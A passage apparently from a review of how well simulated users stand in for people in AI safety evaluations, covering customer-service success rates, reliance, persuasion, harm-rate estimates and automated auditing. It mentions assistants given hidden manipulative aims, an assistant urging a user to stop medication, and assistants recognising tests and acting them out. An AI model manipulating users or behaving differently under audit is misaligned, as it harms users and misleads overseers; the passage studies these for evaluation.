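### Cooperative customers and the definition of success

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a clearer overstatement of task success. It ran all 165 τ-bench retail and airline tasks with 451 people and with 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models than with people. It succeeded less often with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human-like behaviour, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' difficulty following the task instructions, not to greater realism.

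The transcripts suggest that general-purpose models make easy customers because they leave out much of what makes the job hard for an agent, such as terse messages and details given only when asked. About 29% of people's messages contained three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In one task, which was to return an air purifier, the person gave only a name and postcode, then answered further questions one at a time and needed eight turns. GPT-4o wrote full sentences, volunteered what it did and did not remember, and finished in three turns.

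Zhou and colleagues recruited three separate groups of people for the same tasks, so they could also measure how much the groups differed from each other. The calibration error between groups was 8.1 points. A simulator should be judged against that figure rather than zero, because an error built from absolute differences stays above zero when samples are small. By this standard, GPT-4o did well with an error of 9.6 points, while GPT-5.1's error was 17.2.

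The human rate of 63.6% is also imperfect. Participants were role-playing and had no real purifier to return. Zhou and colleagues also kept only the conversations that a GPT-5 judge accepted as faithful role-play, and in a check of 51 conversations, the judge rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If the rejected participants were more difficult customers, the true human rate is lower and the simulators overstate it by more.

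A success rate also depends on who judges success. When the software scored a conversation as a failure, participants judged it successful 70.6% of the time. When the software scored one as a success, they judged it a failure or only a partial success 33% of the time. Replacing the participants with a model does not solve this, because GPT-5.1, rating the same conversations, overstated how human-like the agent seemed by 55% of the scale but was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

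Making simulators behave more like people has had mixed effects on the accuracy of absolute rates. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually and show frustration, its politeness moved closer to the human level, but its calibration error on 50 tasks rose from 18 points to 29. Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to be less polite, which reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but increased it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English.

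### Reliance on an assistant's answer

Whether people rely on an AI system's answer matters more directly for safety, because trusting a wrong answer can cause harm. In a human study called Rel-A.I., Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people questions with only the beginning of an assistant's answer, such as "I'm certain it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the hidden answer or look it up themselves. The questions covered five subjects, including mathematics and law, and the openings were confident, moderate or doubtful. People relied on about 87% of confident answers, 54% of moderate ones and 9% of doubtful ones.

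Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared these 15 published rates with the choices of several open models. The table shows results for two of the models and for simple rules that they fitted to the human data, along with an estimate of how closely a second human study would match the original. Errors are averages in percentage points.

| Source of the prediction | Error in rates | Error in differences between subjects | Rank correlation with people |
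|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 22.5 | 8.3 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 72B | 30.9 | 19.6 | 0.87 |
| Overall human average for every condition | 27.2 | 4.6 | undefined |
| Human average for each kind of wording | 3.2 | 4.6 | 0.94 |
| Second human study of the same size | 2.5 | 3.5 | not given |

Mistral Small had the smallest error in rates of the four larger models tested, but at 22.5 points it was still very large. If the published rates were people's true rates, 30 independent human decisions, two for each of the 15 conditions, would have given an average error of about 21 points, which is smaller than the error from Mistral Small's responses to 540 prompts.

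Qwen 72B ranked the 15 conditions nearly correctly, with a correlation of 0.87, but its rates were further off than a constant guess. The correlation is high because people's reliance depends mainly on the wording, and almost anyone would predict that people rely more on confident wording than on doubtful wording. A rule based only on the wording, and not the subject, reaches a correlation of 0.94.

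Predicting which subjects people rely on AI for is a harder test, and both models did worse on it than assuming no difference between subjects, which gives an error of 4.6 points. Subtraction did not help because the real differences between subjects were small and the simulated ones were larger. Even the simulated effect of wording was too small. Confident wording raised people's reliance by 77 points over doubtful wording, but raised Mistral Small's by only 32.

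These errors would mislead a safety evaluation. Mistral Small relied on 43% of confident answers where people relied on 87%, so an evaluator using it would judge an overconfident assistant to be about half as dangerous as it is. Phi 3.5 mini erred in the opposite direction in a different version of the test, relying on about 77% of doubtful answers where people relied on 9%. Giving Phi varied personas reduced its error in rates from 37.8 points to 20.0 but increased its error in differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2.

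Wang and Hu tested no leading commercial model, and they had to reconstruct which question had which wording because the human study did not publish it. A stronger model might do much better, but an evaluator would need human data to show that before using one for absolute rates.

### Belief change and persuasion

Roy's thesis measured persuasion only on simulated sceptics. Roy's reason for expecting them to work is that models learn from text humans wrote, and so presumably approximate the distribution of human beliefs. Even if they do, they may not change those beliefs the way people do.

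*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* tested this with 3,016 pairs of replies to posts on an online forum. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models read each reply separately while playing the poster and decided whether it changed their view. Cohen's $\kappa$ measures agreement beyond chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, here 50% because half the replies had succeeded. The models' values ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, which means they matched the real outcome between 54% and 59% of the time.

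In the same data, a model's accuracy on individual replies reveals little about the persuasion rate it would report. GLM-4.7 missed many successful replies and would report a rate of 32.5%, while Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted many unsuccessful ones and would report 79.6%. MiniMax-M2.5 misjudged 43.5% of the replies but would report 50.1%, almost exactly the true rate for this sample, because it happened to miss successful replies about as often as it accepted unsuccessful ones. That balance might not hold on a different set of arguments. The sample was designed to have a true rate of 50%, so this figure does not measure how often replies on the forum succeed.

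The rate also depended on the prompt. All eight models became harder to persuade when the researchers asked them to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer. The models' responses also matched one another considerably more than they matched people's.

Simulations can also get the effect of social pressure wrong. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, gave 12 models the demographics and personality scores of 341 people from an earlier experiment on political beliefs. Each person had rated a statement, seen other participants' ratings and then had a chance to revise their own. The simulated copies changed their ratings more than the people had. In 11 of the 12 models, the changes also followed the other participants' views more closely than the people's changes had, significantly so in eight. In one small model, the other participants'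 views had almost no influence, so it isn't safe to assume that a particular simulator will tend to conform at all.

All these outcomes are stated beliefs. Zerhoudi looked at an actual decision, comparing simulators with people's recorded choices about donating to charity after a persuasive conversation. All the simulators overstated engagement, but their error was smaller for differences than for absolute levels, as expected if biases cancel in a comparison. Zerhoudi calls this analysis exploratory and gives no figures, so it supports the direction of the error but not its size.

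*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence for absolute levels measured with simulated people. In the study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example about loneliness or investing. In some conditions the assistant had a hidden aim, which was either beneficial or harmful (for example, making the user more dependent on it). Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four models then predicted the final ratings from the transcripts and the starting ratings.

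Without information about the participant, the models' predictions were close on average, from 1.3 points too low to 2.8 points too high. Predictions for individuals were much worse, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between predicted and actual changes. Real beliefs moved by just under 16 points on average, in either direction, so predicting no change for everyone would have given an average error of that size. GPT-4o's average error was 14.3 points, only slightly better, and Llama 3.1 70B's was 16.6, slightly worse.

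A model can therefore estimate average belief change fairly accurately, at least when it reads what real people wrote. This is easier than playing the user, because real replies already contain signs of agreement or resistance. An accurate average also does not show how many people changed their beliefs a lot, which usually matters more for safety. Llama overpredicted belief change most when the assistant had a harmful aim, which is where an evaluator would most want an accurate number.

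Counting manipulative tactics is no substitute for measuring their effect on people. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o score the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion. Only a general rating of persuasiveness was significantly related to the size of the belief change, with a correlation of 0.14. Akbulut and colleagues also found that the frequency of tactics did not consistently predict their effect. Their experiments tested decisions in public policy, finance and health with real stakes for participants. They extend methods and results that Google had published in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro and in a related safety report, and are an example of a developer using human evidence in its own safety reporting.

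### From a persuasion rate to a harm rate

Even a correct persuasion rate is only one part of a harm rate. Suppose $N$ people use an assistant, and a share $e$ of them encounter a manipulative reply. Of those exposed, a share $p$ are persuaded. Of those persuaded, a share $d$ still hold the belief when they have to make a decision, and a share $c$ of that group act on it and suffer a loss. The number harmed is

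$$H = N \times e \times p \times d \times c.$$

Suppose 2% of a million users are exposed, 30% of those are persuaded, the effect persists in half of those persuaded, and 10% of that remaining group suffer a loss. Then 300 people are harmed. A report that the assistant "manipulates 30% of users" would suggest 300,000, a thousand times as many. Harm can also be underestimated, because a persuasion rate of 1% can cause great harm if all users are exposed and the consequences are severe.

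At best, a test with simulated users estimates only $p$. Its designers choose the exposure when they write the scenarios, so the share of test conversations that contain manipulation does not estimate $e$. The simulation also ends with the conversation, so it cannot show whether a belief later fades or the user loses savings. If the evaluator guesses the other three shares, the errors multiply. Overstating each of the four shares by half makes the final figure about five times the true value.

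Multiplying average exposure to manipulation by average susceptibility can give the wrong persuasion rate even if both averages are right, because the people most likely to encounter manipulation may also be the easiest to manipulate. Suppose 10% of users are vulnerable, with a 10% chance of exposure and a 60% chance of being persuaded if exposed. The figures for everyone else are 1% and 20%. The share of all users who are both exposed and persuaded is 0.78%, but multiplying the average exposure of 1.9% by the average susceptibility of 24% gives only 0.46%. Evaluators therefore need to know which users are exposed, as well as how many.

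There is little human evidence on whether persuasion lasts. Shen and colleagues measured beliefs only immediately after the conversation. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) also followed up with participants one to two months later. In the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in 2025, people who held conspiracy beliefs about the event talked to a model that argued against those beliefs. Their belief fell compared with control groups. At the follow-up, some analyses found reduced belief in other conspiracy theories and some did not. We can't tell from a simulated conversation which of these outcomes to expect.

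### The ethical case for simulating harm

Proma and colleagues say simulation has an advantage for studies that would expose people to hate speech or misinformation. The argument is stronger for more serious harms. Researchers cannot deliberately expose people in a mental health crisis to an assistant that might encourage self-harm just to count how many follow its advice. But if nobody tests the assistant, the first people to encounter the behaviour will be users, who have not agreed to take part in a study and will not be debriefed. A simulated test endangers neither group, so on this view it is better than no test, even though its evidence is imperfect.

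Ethical limits on human studies also remove the data needed to check the simulation. Shen and colleagues left out self-harm, illegal activity and severe coercion, and note that their data may understate manipulation in more serious settings. Seshadri and colleagues studied simulated shopping, which carries minimal risk. Human data are therefore plentiful for mild cases but scarcest for severe ones, where wrong estimates do the most harm. A simulator's accuracy on refunds and investment advice is weak evidence that it can predict how people in despair behave.

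Treating a simulated rate as an upper limit does not remove the need for human data, because an evaluator needs that data to tell whether the rate is an upper or a lower limit. The argument for an upper limit is that simulated users are more easily influenced than people, so an assistant that rarely sways them should be safe. The results of Proma and colleagues and the donation analysis fit that idea, but the reliance results do not. Mistral Small was far less likely than people to trust confident answers, so its rate would have been a lower limit.

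An estimate that is too low can also cause harm. If a developer releases a dangerous assistant because of it, the risk moves from a few hundred consenting participants to a much larger number of users, and the ethical argument has to include those users too.

The argument does justify running simulations to look for dangerous behaviour by the assistant. If an assistant encourages a simulated user to stop taking medication, it has a fault that the developer should fix, whatever share of real patients would obey. Finding no such fault is weaker evidence, because real patients may write things that the simulated ones never did. Neither result provides a rate, and the lack of ethical human data does not justify treating a simulated rate as accurate.

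### Human evidence within ethical limits

Researchers can still collect some human evidence about serious harms indirectly, for example by studying a milder situation that shares the suspected mechanism. To study whether an assistant can exploit loneliness, they might measure whether it persuades people to prefer its advice to a friend's on a trivial choice. For a rate near 50%, a random sample of 100 people gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points, well below the average error of the best reliance simulator. Such studies are cheap enough that evaluators have little excuse for reporting simulated levels of mild effects without running one.

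If a simulator is inaccurate on the low-stakes analogue, researchers have no grounds to trust it on the serious case. Accuracy on the analogue is less informative, because it carries over only if the error stays the same as the stakes rise. It may not, since in the customer service results the simulation's error went from 31 points too low to 21 points too high when the difficulty of the task changed, even with the same agent and shop. Researchers can partly test the assumption by measuring the error at several levels of stakes. If the error grows from trivial choices to choices involving small sums of money, they should expect it to be larger still for life savings. If it stays constant, they have some support for using the simulator at slightly higher stakes, but not for simulating a suicidal crisis.

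Debriefed experiments can go further, because the researchers correct the harm they cause. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had a model argue for a conspiracy theory, and participants' belief in it rose. The researchers then told participants that the model had misled them, and another instance of the model rebutted its false claims. Belief fell, on average, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. This is good evidence that experiments on harmful persuasion can be acceptable for beliefs of this kind.

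Having to correct participants' false beliefs also limits what such experiments can measure. Researchers cannot leave people deceived for two months to see whether a false belief lasts, so long-term evidence comes mostly from persuasion that benefits participants, which may not resemble deception. In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, 16% of the people the model argued out of a conspiracy belief moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those it argued into one. Debriefing also cannot undo an irreversible act, so the method suits beliefs and small, reversible choices better than medical decisions or self-harm.

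Records from deployed systems, such as conversation logs, complaints and incident reports, cover real users with real stakes. They are the natural source for the exposure term, $e$, because logs contain what the assistant wrote and to whom. They are much weaker evidence of susceptibility and consequences. A user who follows bad advice usually does so outside the chat, and incident reports include only people who noticed the harm and reported it, with no reliable count of everyone exposed. If a developer searches the logs with a language model, that model may miss the same forms of manipulation that the simulation missed. People also choose which assistant to use, so a higher rate of harm among one assistant's users may be due to who those users are rather than to the assistant.

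A staged release can solve the problem of self-selection. If a developer gives a new version to a random share of users, any later difference between them and the other users is due to the version or to chance. But serious harms are rare, so detecting an increase takes many users. If the old version harms 0.03% of users, as in the example above, and the new one harms 0.045%, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 260,000 users in each group. By then the new version will have harmed roughly 117 people, about 39 more than the old one would have.

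## Screening, pilot studies and hypothesis generation

Errors in a simulation do less damage when a human study follows, because that study will expose most false leads. Simulation is then worth using if it helps the evaluator choose better candidates for that study than they would have chosen without it. The best evidence on this comes from the social sciences, where researchers have rerun large numbers of human experiments with language models as the participants.

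### Reruns of human experiments

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, reran 154 experiments with GPT-4, a 2023 model, in place of the participants. The experiments came from 50 randomly selected articles in five psychology and management journals. In each, participants read a scenario and answered questions about it. An effect counted as reproduced if it was statistically significant and in the same direction as in people. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the significant main effects (the influence of a single factor) and 47% of the interactions (where one factor changes the influence of another).

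GPT-4 also produced significant results for 71.6% of the main effects that were null in the original human studies. A later version of the study covered 156 experiments and added two models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. According to Hullman and colleagues, the models in that version reproduced up to 81% of main effects and produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were null in the human studies.

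Simulated studies can produce false positives partly because simulated participants tend to vary less than people, as several studies reviewed by Hullman and colleagues found. Suppose a change of wording has no effect on people but shifts a model's ratings by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. With 100 people per group and a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the difference is 0.28, so a gap of 0.2 would not be statistically significant. With 150 simulated participants per group and a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error is 0.09 and the same gap is significant. A researcher can also make almost any simulated difference significant by adding runs.

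Hewitt and colleagues (2024) obtained better results from GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants in the United States. The predicted effects correlated with the actual effects at about 0.85. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so leakage is an unlikely explanation. But Bickley notes, in a commentary on the version published in *Nature* in 2026, that the predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones.

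The corresponding correlation in the first version of Cui and colleagues' study was only 0.46. This may be partly because Hewitt and colleagues had the model predict how groups of people would respond, while Cui and colleagues had it play individual participants. The coding may also matter, because a correlation across effects of both signs is higher when the model gets their direction right, and Cui and colleagues coded every human effect as positive.

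Accuracy also depends heavily on the model. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, the older GPT-3.5 and 119 human experts to forecast effect sizes in a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, the experts' at 0.87 and GPT-3.5's at 0.07.

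However, newer models do not always do well. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. Their benchmark, HumanStudy-Bench, reconstructs 12 human experiments and scores the simulations on 45 hypotheses that later human studies support. Each model played 6,588 participants under each of four kinds of instruction, ranging from no description of the participant to a full life story. In half of the comparisons where people had shown an effect, the simulated participants showed none or the opposite one. Where the direction was right and the human effect was not close to zero, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect.

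Liu and colleagues' main score is the probability that the human and simulated data support the same conclusion:

$$\text{PAS} = \pi_{h,+}\,\pi_{a,+} + \pi_{h,-}\,\pi_{a,-} + \pi_{h,0}\,\pi_{a,0}.$$

Here $\pi_{h,+}$, $\pi_{h,-}$ and $\pi_{h,0}$ are the probabilities of a positive, negative and null effect given the human data, and the terms with $a$ are the corresponding probabilities given the simulated data. If both sets of data make a positive effect 95% likely and a null effect 5% likely, the score is about 0.91. If the simulated data instead make a positive effect 5% likely and a null effect 95% likely, the score is about 0.10. A quarter of the tests scored above 0.9 and 31% scored below 0.1, so a model tended to either clearly reproduce a finding or clearly miss it.

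That result doesn't prove that simulation has become worse since GPT-4, because the experiments differ and several of the ten models are small or cheap versions. The benchmark also measures only misses, because all 45 hypotheses are supported by human data. It can't measure how often a model would produce an effect that people don't show.

### When most candidates are false

The value of a screen depends on both kinds of error and on how many of the candidates are real. Let $\pi$ be the share of candidates that are real effects, $s$ the share of real effects that the simulation flags, and $f$ the share of null effects that it flags. The share of flagged effects that are real is then

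$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose a researcher has 100 candidate effects, of which 10 are real. The table applies four screens to them.

| Screen | Real effects flagged | Null effects flagged | Share of flagged that are real | Share of rejected that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 81% of real and 83% of null effects | 8.1 | 74.7 | 9.8% | 11.0% |
| Flags 76% and 71.6% (GPT-4 in the first version) | 7.6 | 64.4 | 10.5% | 8.6% |
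| Flags 81% and 41.5% | 8.1 | 37.4 | 17.8% | 3.5% |
| Flags 81% and 30% | 8.1 | 27.0 | 23.1% | 2.9% |

At the highest rates in the later version of the study, flagged effects are no more likely to be real than randomly chosen candidates. Those rates may come from different models, but the first version reports both rates for GPT-4, and they give almost the same result. A screen multiplies the odds that a candidate is real by $s/f$, where $s$ is the share of real effects it flags and $f$ is the share of null effects it flags. Reproducing most real effects is therefore useless if the simulation flags null effects just as often. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 30% would more than double the share of real effects among those then tested on people.

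The first two rows may be too pessimistic for a researcher who predicts the direction of an effect. Cui and colleagues counted a real effect as reproduced only if its direction was right, but they counted any significant result for a null effect as a false alarm. If half of those false alarms pointed the wrong way, the researcher could discard that half. The third row shows this case.

The screen probably produces too many false positives even if some of the human nulls were real effects that the original studies were too small to detect. If one in five of the nulls was a real effect and the simulation flagged all of those, it would still have flagged 79% of the rest.

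A follow-up human study can correct false alarms but not misses. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, human tests of the effects flagged in the last row would confirm about 6.5 of the 8.1 real ones and wrongly support about 1.4 of the 27 null ones. The 1.9 real effects that were not flagged would never reach a human test, so no later step would reveal them.

### Ranking by effect size

Researchers can often get more from a simulation by testing only the largest simulated effects instead of all the significant ones. In another invented case, 10 of 100 effects are real. Suppose the simulated effects average 0.35 standard deviations for the real ones and 0.15 for the null ones, with a spread of 0.10 in each group. If there are enough runs to make anything above 0.05 significant, a significance filter passes nearly all the real effects and 84% of the null ones, so only 12% of the flagged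 effects are real. Raising the cutoff to 0.30 leaves about seven real and six null effects. The bias that made null effects significant matters less at the higher cutoff, because it raised them all by a similar amount and the real ones were still larger on average.

This advantage depends on how evenly the simulator exaggerates. If the spread in both groups doubles to 0.20, six real effects and 20 null ones pass the same cutoff, and the share that is real falls from 53% to 23%. Liu and colleagues found such uneven errors in simulations with GPT-5 Nano, which understated some effects and overstated others. GPT-5 Nano had the best effect-size score of the models tested, at 0.29, where 1 means the simulated and human sizes agree perfectly and 0 means they agree no better than if they were unrelated.

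Hullman and colleagues warn that a simulated ranking of effects is less informative than its fine detail suggests, and that only comparison with human data can show how much less in a given field. The order is least reliable among effects of similar size, and even the direction of an effect is uncertain when it is near zero. They cite a study by Manning and colleagues (2024) of social situations such as bargaining over a mug, in which a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects and got two smaller ones wrong. However, the 12 effects came from simulated participants, so the study tested whether a model could predict the results of a simulation, not whether the predictions or the simulation matched human behavior.

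The most relevant test for an evaluator choosing between interventions is a megastudy, a very large experiment that compares many interventions. The correlations Hewitt and colleagues found in 15 megastudies were lower than in their 70 survey experiments, but about as high as those of pooled expert forecasts. Matching experts is an achievement, but asking them is fairly cheap, so a simulation has to improve on their forecasts or add to them.

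Bickley reports that combining a model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. Adding a second model would probably help less than adding human forecasts, because models share forecasting errors much more than people do. An evaluator with time for one more source of predictions should therefore probably ask people first.

The ability to rank messages can be misused. Hewitt and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such posts may still help someone choose the most effective ones from an existing set. Safety evaluators can use the same ability to decide which manipulative messages most need testing.

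### Pilots that debug a study

A pilot study meant only to find faults in the materials needs little realism. Hullman and colleagues mention proposals to use simulated participants to refine attention checks, questionnaire branching and outcome measures before people see them. In a test of a manipulative assistant, a simulated pilot might show that conversations end before the assistant raises its hidden aim, or that some participants skip the final belief question. The researcher can confirm either fault by inspecting the materials, so it doesn't matter whether the simulated user behaves like a person.

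A simulated pilot that finds no problems is much weaker evidence than one that finds some. Simulated respondents do not get tired, so they can't reveal that a questionnaire is too long. They may also need different materials than people do. Cui and colleagues adapted 35% of their prompts, for example by turning pictures into words. A simulation using the adapted version cannot find a fault in the original picture. GPT-4 reproduced 69% of main effects in the adapted experiments and 80% in the others.

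Choosing between two wordings is harder than debugging, because the researcher has to predict how people will respond to each. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tested slight changes in wording that greatly changed the meaning, and found notable differences between human and simulated responses, even with Centaur, a model trained on people's responses in psychology experiments. A simulation could therefore favour a wording that people misunderstand.

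A few human participants can catch many of the faults that simulated participants miss. If an instruction confuses one person in five, a pilot with ten people has an 89% chance of including at least one who is confused. Adding ten people to a simulated pilot costs little, and they may notice faults that no model would.

Researchers also use pilots to decide how many people a full study needs, and here inflated effects are dangerous. For a comparison of two groups with 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about

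$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2},$$

where $d$ is the effect in standard deviations. If the simulated effect is 0.4, the formula gives 98 people per group. If the real effect is half that size, the study needs about 392, and with only 98 it has a 29% chance of detecting the effect. The researcher would probably conclude that a real effect was false, and blame the simulation for a false alarm it had not made.

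Setting the sample size by the smallest effect that would matter in practice is safer than halving every simulated effect. In the first version of Cui and colleagues' paper, simulated effects averaged 1.43 times the human ones, and the human effect was above the whole simulated confidence interval in 29% of cases.

### Testing the rejected cases

A researcher who uses a simulation to screen cases needs to know its miss rate, and can estimate it only by testing some of the rejected cases on people. Suppose an evaluator has 500 scenarios in which an assistant might mislead users. A simulation flags 100 of them, and human tests confirm a problem in 40. The evaluator then tests a random 50 of the 400 rejected scenarios on people and finds three more problems. At that rate, the 400 contain about 24 problems, so the simulation missed about 24 of 64, or 38%.

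The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only three cases. The 95% confidence interval for the share of rejected scenarios with problems runs from about 1% to 17%, so the screen could have missed between 11% and 62% of all problems. Even if the sample of 50 had contained no problems, the screen could still have missed up to about 20, a third of the total.

More certainty requires more human testing. To be 95% confident that the screen missed fewer than one in ten problems, the evaluator would need to test about 180 of the rejected scenarios and find no problems. With the 100 flagged scenarios, that makes 280 human tests instead of 500. The screen still saves money, but much less than counting only the flagged scenarios would suggest. An evaluator who can accept a higher miss rate can save more.

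The sample of rejected cases has to include some that the evaluator feels sure about. Testing only cases on which simulators disagreed, as in the opinion survey experiments, would find problems efficiently but could not reveal problems that all the simulators missed. Evaluators can sample disputed cases more heavily if every rejected case has a known chance of selection and they weight the results accordingly.

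Miss rates also differ by topic, and seem higher on some topics that matter for safety. Hullman and colleagues report that the later version of Cui and colleagues' study reproduced 42% of main effects on socially sensitive topics, such as race and gender, compared with 77% on other topics. A screen with those rates would discard 58% of the real effects on sensitive topics and 23% of those on other topics. In the first version, the odds of reproducing an effect were about 76% lower in studies involving race or ethnicity and 46% lower in those involving ethics, after controlling for other study features.

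Cui and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models answer cautiously on sensitive topics. If so, stronger safety training could make a model less reliable for choosing which sensitive scenarios to test, and simulators from different companies would probably have the same problem. Evaluators should therefore estimate the miss rate for sensitive topics separately, because a low overall rate could hide a high one there.

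### Hypotheses and exploratory breadth

When researchers use simulation only to find hypotheses, false leads are more acceptable, because one success can justify many failures. Hullman and colleagues explain this with the case of a theory that implies many possible effects, most of which don't exist. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a theory about how assistants create emotional dependence is right. If it is, each effect it suggests has a 10% chance of being real, and if it isn't, the chance is 1%. Confirming that one of these effects is real would raise the probability that the theory is right to 91%.

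A test on human participants can be wrong, so a positive result supports a theory less than knowing for certain that the effect is real. If the theory starts at 50% probability, a positive result from a human test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate raises it to 68%. A positive result from a simulation that flags 81% of real effects and 83% of null ones leaves it at 50%. The simulated result therefore does not support the theory, though it may be a good reason to run the human test, for example if the researcher had not thought of the effect before.

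The more serious weakness is that researchers can't use a simulation to discover behaviour that the simulated users never display. Running more conversations helps only if the simulator sometimes produces the behaviour. For example, if a behaviour appears in 1% of simulated conversations, 300 conversations have a 95% chance of containing it at least once.

HumanStudy-Bench includes a classic experiment in which people preferred a guaranteed outcome when the wording emphasised gains and a gamble when it emphasised losses. The simulated participants often chose the guaranteed outcome under both wordings. A researcher who looked for new effects using only such participants could have missed one of the best-known findings in the psychology of decisions. In another experiment, students rated their peers as 1.71 points more comfortable with campus drinking than they were themselves, while the median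 simulated gap was 0.63.

More detailed personas do not reliably improve agreement. Liu and colleagues found no clear improvement from telling a model to play a human participant. Adding demographics raised the average agreement score by 0.034, and adding a life story brought almost no further change on average. The life story raised agreement by more than 0.02 for 15 of the 45 hypotheses and lowered it by more than 0.02 for 11.

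Messeri and Crockett (2024) describe an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis but are exploring a narrower set. Hullman and colleagues expect researchers to be drawn towards questions that suit language models, such as how people react to written messages, and away from those involving tone of voice, gesture or uncontrolled real settings. They compare this with the arrival of cheap online participants, which may have narrowed research towards questions that a survey experiment can answer.

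Models can sometimes predict the results of studies in more natural settings. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used a language model to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments, with an average accuracy of 78%. But a model can only predict the outcome of an experiment that someone has already thought of. The illusion concerns experiments that nobody proposes because nothing in the simulation suggested them.

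In alignment evaluation, a large number of simulated conversations can also give a false impression of coverage. Ten thousand simulated conversations about work and hobbies may cover fewer risks than a hundred real ones, and in PRISM-X people raised controversial subjects that the simulated users mostly avoided. Evaluators can widen the search by taking scenarios from user complaints, conversation logs and interviews with clinicians, or by having people write the opening messages. A simulator can then vary this material cheaply, and the range of problems no longer depends entirely on what the simulator would generate on its own.

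### Automated auditing

Some safety researchers use simulated users mainly to find new problems. With Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, a researcher describes a situation to investigate. One language model, the auditor, then plays the user and any software tools over several turns, and another model scores the assistant's behaviour. The researcher can then read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

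A transcript can prove that an assistant is capable of a behaviour, such as giving the medication advice discussed earlier. The simulated user doesn't have to be typical, as long as a real user could send the same messages in the same circumstances. The evidence is weaker if the auditor also invented tool results that could never occur in practice, or if the assistant recognised the test and acted out the scenario. The researcher also has to check that the scoring model scored the reply correctly.

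How often the behaviour occurs is a separate question, because an auditor searches for trouble and real users mostly do not. Let $g(x)$ be the probability that the assistant misbehaves in situation $x$, $p(x)$ the share of real conversations in that situation, and $q(x)$ the share of the auditor's conversations in it. The real rate and the audited rate are

$$\sum_x p(x)\,g(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_x q(x)\,g(x).$$

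Suppose an assistant misbehaves half the time in one situation and never in any other. If the situation arises in one of every 100,000 real conversations but the auditor creates it in 40% of its own, the assistant misbehaves in 20% of the transcripts and 0.0005% of real conversations. The audited rate is 40,000 times the real rate, even though every transcript is genuine and the auditor may perfectly imitate the few users who reach that situation. An audit can also underestimate the rate if the auditor never creates a situation that is common in real use and in which the assistant misbehaves.

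Repeated attempts make the difference larger. An assistant that misbehaves in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of misbehaving at least once in 100, so an auditor that tries many times and saves only the worst conversation will usually have an alarming example. Rerunning the same conversation many times and keeping every result gives an estimate of $g(x)$, but estimating $p(x)$ still requires records of real use.

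Comparing audited rates between assistants is safer only if the auditor puts them in the same situations. An adaptive auditor changes its approach based on each reply, so it may find a weakness in one assistant that it never looked for in another. Evaluators can take the messages that succeeded against each assistant and replay them to the other. This is fairest for single messages, because later messages in a long conversation may not make sense after a different reply.

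### Minimum standards for exploratory simulation

A reader cannot judge a screen from the successful candidates alone. If researchers simulate 100 interventions, test the top five on people and publish the two that work, the paper contains no evidence that the simulation was better than choosing five at random. A credible exploratory study should therefore meet at least these conditions:

1. The researchers record the candidates, prompts, number of runs and selection rule before looking at the simulated results. They also record the exact model version, because, as Bickley notes, companies can change or retire a model without notice.
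2. They report every candidate they simulated, including the rejected ones and any runs in which the model refused to take part.
3. They test a random sample of the rejected candidates on people and publish the estimated miss rate with its uncertainty.
4. They validate the simulator against human responses for each new application, as *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* recommends.
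5. They publish the simulated and human results together, including the cases where the two disagree.

Hullman and colleagues argue for the last of these because it would let researchers learn from experience how coarse simulated rankings are. A single study may include too few human tests to estimate a miss rate or a false-alarm rate well, but many laboratories reporting both sets of results could build a record for each kind of question. An evaluator planning a new test of manipulation could then check how often simulation had picked the right scenarios in similar tests, and decide how many of the scenarios it rejected should still be tested on people.

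## Whether quality checks on simulators detect the errors that matter

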